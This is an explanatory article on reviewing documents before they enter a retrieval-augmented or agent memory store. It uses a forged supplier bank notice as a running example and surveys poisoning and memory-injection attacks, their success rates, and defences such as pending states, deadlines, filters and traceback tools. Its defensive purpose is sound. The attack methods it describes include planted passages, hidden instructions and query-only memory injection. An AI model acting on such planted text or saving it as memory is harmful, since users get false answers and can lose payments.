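# Human and automated review of documents before they enter a retrieval-augmented memory

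## What is a review gate, and what is it meant to stop?

A review gate stops an AI system from using a new document or saved note to answer questions until a person, a program or a fixed rule approves it. Gates are needed because many assistants supplement what a language model learned in training by first looking things up in a store of text, such as company wikis, policy folders, web pages or notes from earlier conversations. Anyone who can add text to that store gains some influence over the answers.

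Suppose a company's staff ask an assistant about internal matters such as hotel spending limits, who signs contracts, and which bank account a supplier uses. Someone submits a forged notice, on what looks like the supplier's letterhead, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving the forger's own account number. If the notice enters the assistant's document store, the next clerk who asks where to send a payment may get that number in an answer that looks like any other.

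### From a document to an answer

The lookup method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first cuts each document into chunks, often about a paragraph long. A neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores these vectors. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into a vector, and a retriever fetches the $k$ chunks whose vectors are nearest to it. Researchers commonly set $k$ to 5. The system then puts those chunks and the question into one prompt, which the language model uses to write its answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), which describes this pipeline formally, notes that one store may mix public sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit with private ones such as a hospital's patient records.

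The ranking rests on a single score. For a question $Q$ and a chunk $T$ it is

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders and Sim is a measure of closeness, usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors or their dot product. Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote the chunk or whether it is true. A forged notice that talks about nothing except the supplier's bank account will probably score higher than the genuine registration form, where the account number is one field among many.

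### Memory that an agent writes for itself

A policy library changes when somebody edits it, but an AI agent often has a long-term memory that the agent itself also writes to. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. According to *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), RAG typically reads from a static collection to support a single answer, while agent memory is lasting state that the system keeps updating. Microsoft (2026) says that assistants such as its own Copilot save information including a user's preferred style, details of past projects and standing instructions like "always respond formally".

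*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) follows a memory entry through four stages: write, read, consolidate and share. Consolidation means compressing recent experience into summaries that the agent keeps, and sharing means that other agents read the same store. A falsehood can pass through both stages without whoever planted it doing anything more.

A wrong approval can do more harm in a persistent store than in an application without memory, where an attacker's gain ends with the request. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can recall a poisoned entry in an indefinite number of later sessions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the damage on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each question, the attack added three short, plainly worded exchanges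 containing a wrong fact. In one, the assistant tells a user with 20 Spotify playlists that there are 15. The false entries made up 1.2% of the store, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which helps a great deal, and the test used only Karunanidhi's own memory system, but the attacker did not try to tune the wording.

### What a planted text has to achieve

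Getting text into a store can be easy. Attackers can edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website that a crawler will index, and an insider can write directly to a private company store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions the text must then meet. It must rank among the top $k$ chunks for the target question (the retrieval condition), and once in the prompt, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

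Their method meets the conditions separately. A language model writes a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, and the attacker checks that a model given the passage repeats that answer. In the worked example, the passage is about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. The attacker then puts the target question in front of the passage, because no text is closer to a question than the question itself. With five such texts per target question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time or better across three public question sets. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it succeeded 97% of the time against a store of 2.7 million clean passages.

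The comparison attacks in the same study illustrate the conditions. When Zou and colleagues planted only the question itself, the retriever always fetched it, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of Natural Questions targets. An optimised string that the retriever never fetched succeeded on 2%. A false passage without the question in front succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions targets, where the retriever found about half of the planted texts. It succeeded on all targets from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, where the retriever found nearly all of the planted texts. So a false passage on the right topic often needs no retrieval trick, and a forged notice about a supplier's bank account is such a passage.

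The 2024 setting favors the attacker, though, because with five planted texts and a $k$ of 5, the poison can fill the model's whole context and leave no honest passage to contradict it. Later attacks use only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which presents the right answer as out of date and the wrong one as current. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) went further in *DenialRAG*, using a planted passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a false explanation for why it is wrong. In one example, the system is asked how many episodes a season of *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, but the retrieved passage gives 24 and says the "misconception" of 23 came from counting a two-part finale once. Removing the denial of the correct answer lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage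 points on average.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran several single-document attacks against eight models, using only questions that each system had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the attacker's answer, as a range across three question sets.

| Attack, one document each | Mistral-7B (small, open) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 61–73 | 40–66 | 30–46 |
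| Direct injection | 41–57 | 91–99 | 53–57 |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten by a model) | 70–85 | 80–91 | 69–91 |
| DenialRAG | 86–94 | 62–77 | 31–44 |

Newer models are not safer against every attack. DenialRAG is much less effective on GPT-5.5, but CorruptRAG is only slightly less effective. Direct injection works far better on GPT-5.2 than on the small open model.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% for a single document that justifies the "new" answer with an invented chain of events and list of authorities. That range deserves more caution because the models were small and each figure comes from one run. For Natural Questions, the index also held only 115 to 127 clean passages beside 100 planted ones, so retrieval was hardly an obstacle.

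The table's single-document figures are also probably too high, perhaps by a lot, because Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the wrong answer appears in the reply, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, rescored such answers on HotpotQA with one planted passage. String matching counted 60 successes in 100, but a second language model, acting as judge, classed only 35 as endorsing the false answer and 9 more as uncertain. Zou and colleagues had found little difference between string matching and human reading, but they used five planted texts, so the model may have had nothing else to discuss. Even a one-in-three chance of quoting the forger's account number would be unacceptable in a payments department.

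### Three kinds of bad content

Some bad content is instructions to the model, which may be hidden from human readers. The forged notice might include a line in white type telling the assistant to quote the new account and never mention the old one. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later, in unrelated tasks. A filter can look for this kind of text because it addresses the model and tells it to do something.

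A plain false statement has no such form. A forger or a real supplier that has changed banks could write "Please pay all invoices from 1 March into the account below." Karunanidhi points out that the playlist entry's only defect is its wrong number, which a program cannot detect by reading the entry alone. The screening software in that study let through all 360 false entries.

Some genuine documents also should not supply the answer, because they are outdated or were never issued by someone with the authority to do so. Last year's supplier list may give a bank account that the supplier has since closed. A draft travel policy in a shared folder may be complete and well written, but never signed by the finance director. Neither case involves an attacker, but attackers do imitate the replacement of outdated documents. CorruptRAG, DenialRAG and ToxicRAG all present a falsehood as a correction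 to older sources, so a reviewer who reads "this replaces our previous notice" may be looking at a routine update or an attack.

### What an approver has to judge

A review gate acts on the retrieval condition. A strict gate keeps each pending item out of the searchable store, so the item cannot rank among the top $k$ however persuasive it is. Most published defences instead assume that poisoned text is already in the store and try to limit its effect when a question is asked. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five such defences. The one with the largest reductions in many settings takes a vote among separate groups of passages. It cut DenialRAG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 89% to 17% on Natural Questions, but the attack still succeeded 42% of the time against another small model on HotpotQA.

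Whether the gate does any good depends on what the approver judges, which may be any of at least four things. Safety is whether the text contains instructions or other material meant to manipulate the model. Truth is whether what the text says is correct. Authority is whether someone entitled to issue the text did issue it, and whether it is the version in force. Relevance is whether the text belongs in this store.

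The forged notice passes some of these checks. In its plain form it contains no instructions, so it passes on safety, and it is clearly relevant to a policy assistant that handles supplier questions. Nobody can tell whether the notice is true just by reading it, so a clerk would have to call the supplier on a number already in the company's files, not the one printed on the notice. To check its authority, the clerk would also have to consult the company's rule about who may change payment details.

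A document's authority is also a separate question from its truth. In Karunanidhi's system, each memory carries a trust label that records the channel it came through, but an entry from an untrusted channel may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong. A gate with a single approve button doesn't show what the reviewer checked. They may have considered only whether the document looked malicious, while everyone downstream assumes the approval means the bank details are correct. A false approval lets the forgery in, but a false refusal also causes harm, because the clerk keeps paying into a closed account after a genuine change.

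### How far the attacks have left the laboratory

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers attacking their own systems. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* describes another demonstration, GhostWriter, in which a team at New Mexico State University got roughly 98% of its malicious entries into agents' memories, and about 60% of them took effect later. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) cites David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who said in November 2026 that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that the demonstrations come mostly from researchers.

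In February of that year, Microsoft had published field evidence that seems at first to contradict him. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts with which 31 companies tried to write something favourable into an assistant's memory. The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. A free software package supplied the code for the buttons.

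The two accounts are more compatible than they appear, because Microsoft found real businesses doing marketing, with no hackers or scammers among them, while Kasabji was talking about attackers. Microsoft also counted only attempts. It gives no figure for how many users clicked or how many memories changed, and it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, with some earlier behaviours in Copilot no longer reproducible. The count does show that ordinary firms will try to write to other people's AI memory once the tools are cheap. For most organisations in 2026, the most likely planted memory is probably an advertisement, while a forged bank notice is rarer but causes a much larger loss. The advertisements also arrive through the user's own click, as if the user had typed the request, so a gate that checks only document uploads would miss them.

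## How does a pending state keep content out of answers?

A pending state separates storage from retrieval. The system saves a new document immediately but marks it as pending, and search returns only documents whose status allows it. The forged bank notice can then stay in the database for days, already split into chunks and converted to vectors, without its account number reaching a clerk.

An item can pass through six states:

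| State | What has happened | Can the search return it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The item has arrived and nothing has checked it | No, unless the store admits everything at once |
| Pending | The item is waiting for a decision | No under a strict gate; for a limited time under provisional visibility |
| Approved | A person, program or rule has let it in | Yes |
| Refused | A reviewer has turned it down | No |
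| Expired | The deadline passed before anyone decided | No, but a late approval can bring it back |
| Revoked | Someone has withdrawn an earlier approval | No |

The system needs to record whether an item was refused or expired, even though users can't tell the difference because neither kind appears in answers. Nobody has judged an expired item, and it may well be sound, so a late approval should restore it. A refused item should stay out unless somebody reopens the review.

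A pending state doesn't require a human reviewer. *CALM* (2026), a design for managing the memory of long-running agents, starts every new memory as a "candidate". The memory becomes active if the user directly stated at least one piece of the evidence for it, or if its confidence score reaches 0.60. It becomes stable with two pieces of evidence or a score of 0.80. A rule like this would probably let in the marketing prompts that Microsoft found, because they would count as the user's own statements.

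### "Waiting for review" in a real product

Gauzy is business-management software with a document hub and an AI assistant that answers from it. Gauzy's *Reviews & Approvals* lists four reasons a document may go into the review queue, and the reason determines whether the assistant can use the document while it waits.

| Status in Gauzy | Can the assistant use the document? |
|---|---|
| Waiting because an AI wrote it | No |
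| Waiting because the AI classifier was unsure what it was | No |
| Waiting because the software could not read its text | The review does not block it, but there is no text to use |
| Waiting because somebody asked for a review | Yes, if the assistant was already using it |
| Rejected | No |
| Approved | Yes, once someone has also imported it |

If a colleague suspects the forged notice and clicks "Request review" when it is already in use, the assistant keeps quoting the forger's account number until a reviewer gets to it, according to this table. But according to the banner on a flagged document and the instructions for requesting a review, both in the same documentation, the document stays out of AI answers until someone approves it. The table's footnote is more specific and is probably accurate, but a customer who relies on this feature should test it. Anyone who can edit a document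 can request a review, so if a request did block the document, one click could take the travel policy out of service.

Gauzy's *AI Knowledge* describes a second switch that someone must use to import an approved document before the assistant can draw on it. The software then splits the document into passages for the assistant. Turning the switch off deletes those passages and immediately ends the document's use in answers, but the file stays in the hub. Similarly, in Aisera's *How to Review Crawled Knowledge Documents*, a reviewer must commit the reviewed documents, and the app uses them only after someone has retrained it on them.

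An administrator can make import the default for new uploads, so the two switches don't always provide two layers of protection. Gauzy's queue is mainly meant to keep an AI's guesses from becoming evidence for its next answers, and most documents never enter it. If a person wrote a forged notice and the classifier confidently labelled it as supplier correspondence, it would go straight into the assistant's knowledge. AthenaHQ's *Knowledge Base Review* describes a similar arrangement, in which the software automatically approves claims that its AI extracted with high or medium confidence, and the pending queue mostly holds the rest. In both products, the AI's confidence determines what a person sees, and that confidence can be high about what a letter says even if the letter is forged.

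### Four policies for an item that is waiting

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, studied stores that take in new content continuously while people are asking questions. They compared four policies:

- Immediate admission makes every item searchable on arrival, with no check at all.
- Verify-before-visible keeps every item out until the verifier, which here is a program, has approved it.
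- Provisional visibility without a deadline makes the item searchable on arrival and leaves it there until the verifier rejects it, however long that takes.
- Provisional visibility with a deadline also makes the item searchable on arrival, but hides it if no approval has come in time.

Xu and colleagues propose the last policy, which they call fail-closed. Under it, the system treats any item without a decision as unapproved.

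The deadline gives a guarantee about exposure. Let $t_{\text{visible}}$ be the moment when the search can first return the item, and let $T_p$ be the time allowed before expiry. If nobody has decided by then, a timer changes the item's status at $t_{\text{visible}} + T_p$. The change has no effect until the search acts on it, and that takes a further delay, $\delta_{\text{hide}}$. Unreviewed exposure, $E_u$, runs from $t_{\text{visible}}$ to the moment when the search stops returning the item as unreviewed. Without a decision, that moment is $t_{\text{visible}} + T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}$. A decision before the deadline can only bring it forward. Subtracting the starting time gives

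$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}.$$

The formula can omit the reviewer's speed only if the timer runs separately from the review queue. If a single worker process handles reviews and expiries in the order they arrive, the instruction to hide the forged notice may wait behind 50 reviews, and the notice stays searchable until the worker reaches it. In a simulation with a 50-fold backlog, Xu and colleagues found that exposure lasted about 50 times $T_p$ with a shared queue and about one $T_p$ with a separate timer. In a real-time test on Milvus Lite, a small version of the vector database Milvus, a backlog of about five seconds extended exposure to roughly five times $T_p$ with a shared queue, while exposure stayed at 1.00 times $T_p$ with a separate timer. For the same reason, hiding an item should need only one quick write to its status, with the slower deletion of its vector left for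 later.

An approval can also arrive just after the deadline. Suppose the deadline is noon, and the verifier finishes one second before it, but the approval reaches the database one second after. Xu and colleagues use the time the database commits the result, so the item becomes hidden at noon and the late approval then changes it from hidden to approved. Each change is a compare-and-set operation, in which the database updates the status only if the current status matches the one the program specified, so the timer and the verifier can't both move the same item out of pending. If the finishing time counted instead, a slow verifier could keep an item visible past noon by reporting later that it had finished in time.

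Each item gets only one provisional period, so once hidden, it can return only if it is approved. But this rule applies to each item separately, so an attacker could keep the text visible almost continuously by submitting a new copy of the notice whenever the last one expires, unless the gate also detects duplicates or limits how much one source can submit.

### What the deadline achieved in tests

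For their main test, Xu and colleagues built a store of 600 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of old internet discussions, with 75 posts from each of eight categories, including science, religion and politics. The questions were the opening words of other posts. Each planted passage repeated a target question and added assertive filler, much as PoisonedRAG does. The team generated five workloads and used an ideal verifier, whose decisions were always correct but sometimes late.

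When the verifier was badly backlogged, searches on the targeted questions returned planted text a median of 49 times under immediate admission and 34 times under provisional visibility without a deadline. Adding a one-second deadline reduced the median to 7. Searches under verify-before-visible returned none in any workload. Results varied little across the five workloads, ranging from 42 to 49 under immediate admission, 29 to 34 under provisional visibility without a deadline, and 6 to 7 with the deadline.

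The length of the deadline accounts for most of this. When the team raised it from 0.15 seconds to 0.3, 1 and 2 seconds, the median number of poisoned retrievals rose from 1 to 3, 7 and 14. When the verifier kept up with arrivals, provisional visibility gave 3 poisoned retrievals with or without a deadline, because the verifier made its decisions before the deadline. The deadline also did not weaken the planted text while it was visible. In a parallel experiment with artificial vectors, the poison displaced 20% of the clean results under all three policies that exposed it, though for different lengths of time.

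Verify-before-visible also delays clean content. Under backlog, it kept new clean items out of search for 6.3 seconds, while provisional visibility made them searchable within 3 milliseconds. In the experiment with artificial vectors, however, all six new clean items in every workload expired after one second of provisional visibility, before the verifier reached them. Five of the six later came back, after a median gap of 5.3 seconds, and the last was still hidden when measurement ended. Clean items therefore became reliably available after about 6.3 seconds under both policies, and provisional visibility only added one second of search access at the start.

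Xu and colleagues also counted only poison retrievals and did not generate answers, so nobody can tell how many of the 7 or 34 retrievals would have misled a user. Their ideal verifier also never approves a bad item. When they made it wrongly approve one, two or three planted items, the median number of poison retrievals under the one-second deadline rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15, respectively. They also replayed the decisions of a detector they had built, and every planted item it wrongly approved stayed visible until the end of the run.

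### When the reviewer is a person

These experiments ran in seconds, while a person may take hours. If a review takes time $R$, a harmful item is visible for whichever is shorter, $R$ or $T_p$, plus the small enforcement delay. A sound item is then missing for whatever remains of $R$ after the deadline. For a review that takes six hours, the choices look like this:

| Deadline | A harmful item is visible for | A sound item is missing for |
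|---|---|---|
| None: verify-before-visible | 0 | 6 hours |
| 1 second | about 1 second | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 8 hours | 6 hours | 0 |

Each hour that sound items are available before review is also an hour of exposure to harmful ones. No deadline avoids this tradeoff, because the system can't distinguish the two until they are reviewed. With fast automated checks, the delay may be too short for this to matter, but human review takes long enough that somebody has to choose between earlier access to sound items and less exposure to harmful ones.

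Whether provisional visibility is worthwhile then depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the share of submissions that are harmful, $b$ the benefit of having a sound item available for an hour, and $h$ the harm from an hour of a bad one. Provisional visibility pays only if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h.$$

If one notice in a thousand is forged, releasing notices without approval is worthwhile only if an hour of exposure to a forged notice does less than 999 times as much harm as an hour of access to a genuine one does good. Canteen menus easily meet this condition. Changes of bank details probably don't, because waiting until the afternoon does a clerk little harm, while a payment to a forger may be unrecoverable. Xu and colleagues' protocol allows a different deadline for each item according to its risk, so a company could set a one-day deadline for menus and hold anything about payments until it is approved.

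A separate timer is even more useful with human reviewers than with an automated verifier, because people are not always at work. If a notice arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday and its reviewer sees it at 9 a.m. on Monday, it spends 64 hours in the store. With provisional visibility and no deadline, the assistant could quote it for all 64. But if the deadline is very short, clerks who ask before and after it get different account numbers, with no explanation of what changed. For high-stakes documents with human reviewers, plain verify-before-visible is the better policy.

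### How the search leaves out pending items

A pending status keeps a document out of answers only if the search filters by status. Willison (2025), in *3rd November 2025*, passes on an example from Alex Jacobs, who wrote about running a large vector index. Each document is labelled draft, published or archived, and a user's search should return only published ones. There are two common ways to do this. The program can search first and then remove unpublished documents from the results, or it can apply the filter as part of the search.

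Filtering afterwards is simple, but it can leave too few results. If the system retrieves the five nearest chunks and three are pending, the model gets only two, even if the store has many approved chunks slightly further away. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* warns that this method may return significantly fewer than $k$ results when the filter is restrictive. According to pgEdge's documentation for pgvector, an add-on for vector search in the Postgres database, the fast index scans 40 candidates by default, so if only a tenth of the rows match the filter, about four remain on average. Newer versions of pgvector can keep scanning until they find more.

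The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than the answer needs. If the search fetches $\alpha k$ candidates and a share $h$ of them is hidden, then $\alpha k(1-h)$ remain. The system falls short of $k$ when

$$\alpha k(1-h) < k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad h > 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Fetching twice as many candidates as needed is enough if no more than half of them are hidden, and fetching four times as many is enough if no more than three quarters are. The hidden share can be much higher near a particular question than in the whole store. Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a store and fetched twice the needed number. Searches came up short 0.7% of the time when they hid items at random, 8% when they hid items in clusters by topic, and 26% when they deliberately hid the items closest to the test questions. Fetching four times the needed number eliminated the shortages in all three cases,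 but it meant more candidates to transfer and check.

Pending items will often cluster like this, for instance when someone uploads forty drafts of a new travel policy in one afternoon. An attacker might also do damage without getting anything approved, because enough pending notices about one supplier could fill the candidate list and leave no room for the genuine registration form. Xu and colleagues' 26% comes from a similar arrangement, though they did not test such an attack.

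Filtering inside the index avoids the shortage, because the search skips hidden items and continues until it has $k$ eligible ones, if that many exist. But the index then needs an up-to-date copy of every item's status. A large vector database runs on several machines, and for a short time after an administrator hides an item, a machine may still read the old status (a stale read).

How long searches keep returning a hidden item depends on the database's consistency level, a setting that few reviewers will ever see. *Consistency Level*, by Zilliz, the maker of Milvus, describes four levels for its cloud service. At Strong, a search waits until the machine has received all the latest changes. The default, Bounded, gives faster answers from data that may be slightly old, and Zilliz's *ConsistencyLevel* puts its default tolerance at five seconds. Xu and colleagues hid 200 items at each level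 on a single machine. With Strong and Session, no completed search returned a hidden item. With Bounded and Eventually, the loosest level, searches kept returning hidden items for a median of about 0.3 seconds, and about 0.4 seconds for the slowest twentieth. That delay added more than 40% to a one-second deadline, though it would hardly matter for a deadline of several hours. A single run on a store of 200 items is weak evidence about delays on a busy cluster.

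Xu and colleagues avoid stale reads by keeping the official status in a separate small database, which their program checks after each search. This requires fetching extra candidates. In their revocation tests, no search using this method returned a revoked item. When they relied on the filter inside Milvus Lite instead, between 29% and 48% of test searches immediately after the revocation still returned one. A store could also use both methods, with the index filter keeping the list full and the separate check catching revoked items that the filter misses.

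### Tracing a bad answer after a false approval

Once a reviewer has approved the forged notice, the deadline no longer helps. The exposure window lasts until somebody notices a wrong answer, finds the text behind it and revokes it. Noticing may take longest, because a clerk who pays the forger has no reason to report the answer, and the company may learn about it only when the real supplier complains.

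Software can help find the text. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer. It fetches the five passages nearest to the question and shows each one to a language model, together with the question and the reported answer. The model judges whether the passage was written to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is correct. RAGForensics sets aside the passages that the model marks and searches again without them, repeating this until it has five passages that the model has not marked.

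Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three sets of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each kind of attack. The attacks were two forms of PoisonedRAG and one that planted instructions, with five or more planted texts for each question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the sound ones. The team also tried hiding the correct answer inside the planted text to confuse the judge, which makes the text similar to a DenialRAG passage. RAGForensics still missed fewer than 5%.

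RAGForensics did much worse against a different kind of attack, which makes a system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), written by largely the same team that built RAGForensics, tested it on four such attacks using two sets of questions. It missed between 54% and 87% of the planted texts because instructions inside them misled the judging model too. The result is believable, since a research group has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own earlier tool.

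Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgment. It ranks the store by closeness to the question and feeds the passages to the model in groups of five, going down the list until half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each passage in those groups on how close its vector is to the question's, how well it allows a small model to predict the question, and how likely it makes that model to give the wrong answer. It averages these scores, divides the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, and treats the high-scoring ones as planted. RAGOrigin missed almost no planted passages in the main tests, which included the four attacks that had defeated RAGForensics. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most \$0.0004 in charges for the outside model.

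Both tools need a person to check the result before any text is deleted. RAGOrigin's last step always flags at least one text, so the operator must first establish that a planted document, rather than the model's own mistake, caused the error. RAGForensics suggests removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, poisoning was not the cause.

Users could also abuse the report button. RAGForensics, by design, does not check whether the reported answer is true, and *Who Taught the Lie?* assumes that users report honestly. A forger could report the genuine account number as a mistake, and either tool might then identify the real registration form as the source of the error. If the software automatically removed the documents it identified, a forger could use false reports to delete correct documents.

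### How much to remove

An administrator can trace what else came in with a bad passage only if the store recorded where each vector came from. In Xu and colleagues' design, the record includes the vector's document and version, its source, the batch in which it arrived and the larger chunk to which it belonged. The administrator can then revoke a single item, a batch or everything from a source without rebuilding the store.

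In their revocation test, revoking by source, by batch and by exact item each caught all of the poison, but the methods differed in how much clean content they also removed. The collateral loss was about 83% by source, about 43% by batch and 0% by exact item.

Revoking by item looks best in those figures, but the team running the test knew which items were bad. A real administrator has to judge from the evidence. If the notice came through a supplier's stolen password, everything uploaded with that password since the theft is suspect, and removing only the notice may leave a second forgery in place. If an honest employee uploaded one forged letter among fifty good documents, revoking the whole batch would needlessly discard a day's work. Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence justifies. With human reviewers available, a company could also revoke broadly at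 first, then return the clean-looking items to pending so reviewers can restore them.

### Summaries, copies and backups

Revoking an item leaves in place whatever the system has already made from it. An agent that read the forged notice last week may have saved a summary saying that the supplier has changed banks, and that summary has its own entry and status. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, treats deletion as a cascade that has to reach summaries, vectors, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills. One repair method it describes withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and restores only what passes a new check. This works only if the system recorded which entries came from which. An agent that compresses fifty conversations into one paragraph usually destroys that record, so nobody can tell which sentence came from the notice. *Safety in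 Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also concludes that recovery has to cover everything derived from the source, with a separate check for each copy or derived rule.

Some memory products fail earlier. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested the agent-memory systems Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers loaded each one with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. None of the five enforced revocation in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded the revocation. Other times it recorded the revocation but did not show it to the application, or showed it and returned the old policy anyway.

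The researchers' remedy is a guard that checks every retrieved result before it reaches the agent and withholds anything it can establish is revoked, as well as facts that conflict with their replacements. The guard worked wherever the revocation label was visible or the returned facts contradicted each other. It does not cover cases where the system never stored the revocation and the search returns only the old policy, because the guard then has nothing to compare that policy with.

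Backups can also bring a revoked item back. Say a company copies its store every Monday, revokes the forged notice on Wednesday and loses a disk on Friday. When it restores Monday's copy, the notice returns marked as approved. So Xu and colleagues call for tombstones, which are permanent records that an item is revoked. The company must keep them for as long as any old copy exists and apply them whenever it restores or rebuilds the store, before search resumes. The tombstones therefore have to be stored outside the backup. Xu and colleagues proposed this part of the protocol but did not test a restore.

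If a tombstone lists only the item's number and the original file is still in a shared folder, the next routine import may load the file again under a new number. A fingerprint of the text would catch an identical copy, but not one in which a forger had changed a few words. That version would have to go through review like any other submission.

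## Where must the gate stand to cover everything that enters memory?

A gate protects only the write paths that run through it. Suppose a company reviews every file that staff upload to its assistant. A forged bank notice uploaded this way would go to review. But the same notice would skip review if it arrived in a shared folder that the assistant copies every night, or on a web page that the assistant reads while looking up a supplier.

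### The ways in

| Write path | How the forger's account number could arrive | Where a gate could act |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | A clerk adds the notice to the policy library | When the clerk submits it |
| Synchronised folder | Someone saves the notice to a shared drive | When the nightly copy runs |
| Crawled page | A crawler fetches a supplier page that the forger has edited | After every fetch |
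| Tool result | The agent opens an email and keeps a fact from it | When the agent saves the fact |
| Conversation turn | A user asks the assistant to remember the new account | When the assistant saves it |
| The agent's own notes | The agent makes a payment and saves the steps for next time | When the agent saves the steps |
| Derived content | Software turns the notice into a summary or a graph entry | Before the software reads the notice |

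People who upload a file or ask an assistant to remember something usually know that they are writing to its memory. On the other paths, the write is a side effect of another action. Anyone who can save a file to a synchronised folder can write to the assistant's memory, though the manager who gave them access was probably thinking only of colleagues who would open the file. In the Forcepoint scenario that TechRadar describes, the assistant stores a web page's claim that a certain company is the official emergency booking provider, then repeats it a month later to a user with a cancelled flight.

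### How an agent decides what to keep

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort an agent's writes into four channels, according to what triggers the write and what determines its content:

- In an explicit write, the agent reads an instruction to remember something and saves it as given.
- In a policy-driven write, the developer has told the agent to keep useful information, and the model decides what is useful.
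- In a compaction write, the conversation has grown too long or the session is ending, so the agent condenses it into a summary and stores that.
- In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a skill that it can reuse.

An outsider can exploit any of these by planting text in something the agent will read. According to Dash and colleagues, agents typically have no check between deciding to write something to memory and storing it.

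The team built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases covering tasks such as email, browsing and file handling. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent works on material that contains a planted message, and a second model, the judge, then checks whether the message is in the agent's memory. In the second, a user asks a related question, and the judge checks whether the message affects the response. The team tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often each agent saved the planted message, and how often a saved message affected the later session.

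| Planted text | Channel | OpenClaw saved it (%) | Saved text had an effect (%) | Hermes saved it (%) | Saved text had an effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember | Explicit | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | Explicit | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| A claim repeated across the material | Compaction | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| A plain false fact | Policy-driven | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
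| A false record of past success | Policy-driven | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| A harmful step within a task | Experience-to-procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58 | 62 |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. The unweighted average across rows is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to search. The comparison covers only one model. In the email, Slack and browsing cases, the agent received the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted external data. A real attacker's text would probably not have that label, so rates in practice could be higher.

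These results support putting the gate at the point where the agent saves something. A gate there covers all four channels, since each ends in a save. A filter that checks incoming text for commands to remember would probably miss a plain false fact, which Hermes saved in 65% of cases. However, a gate at the save can check only the finished note, which for a compaction write may be one paragraph drawn from dozens of sources.

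### Records planted by asking questions

Conversation turns need a gate even when no user can edit the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called MINJA. It targets agents that save past questions and their own reasoning in a memory shared by all users, then retrieve similar records as worked examples. An attacker with an ordinary account asks questions that lead the agent to write a false connection into its reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent saves that reasoning. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the false reasoning and answer from the second patient's file.

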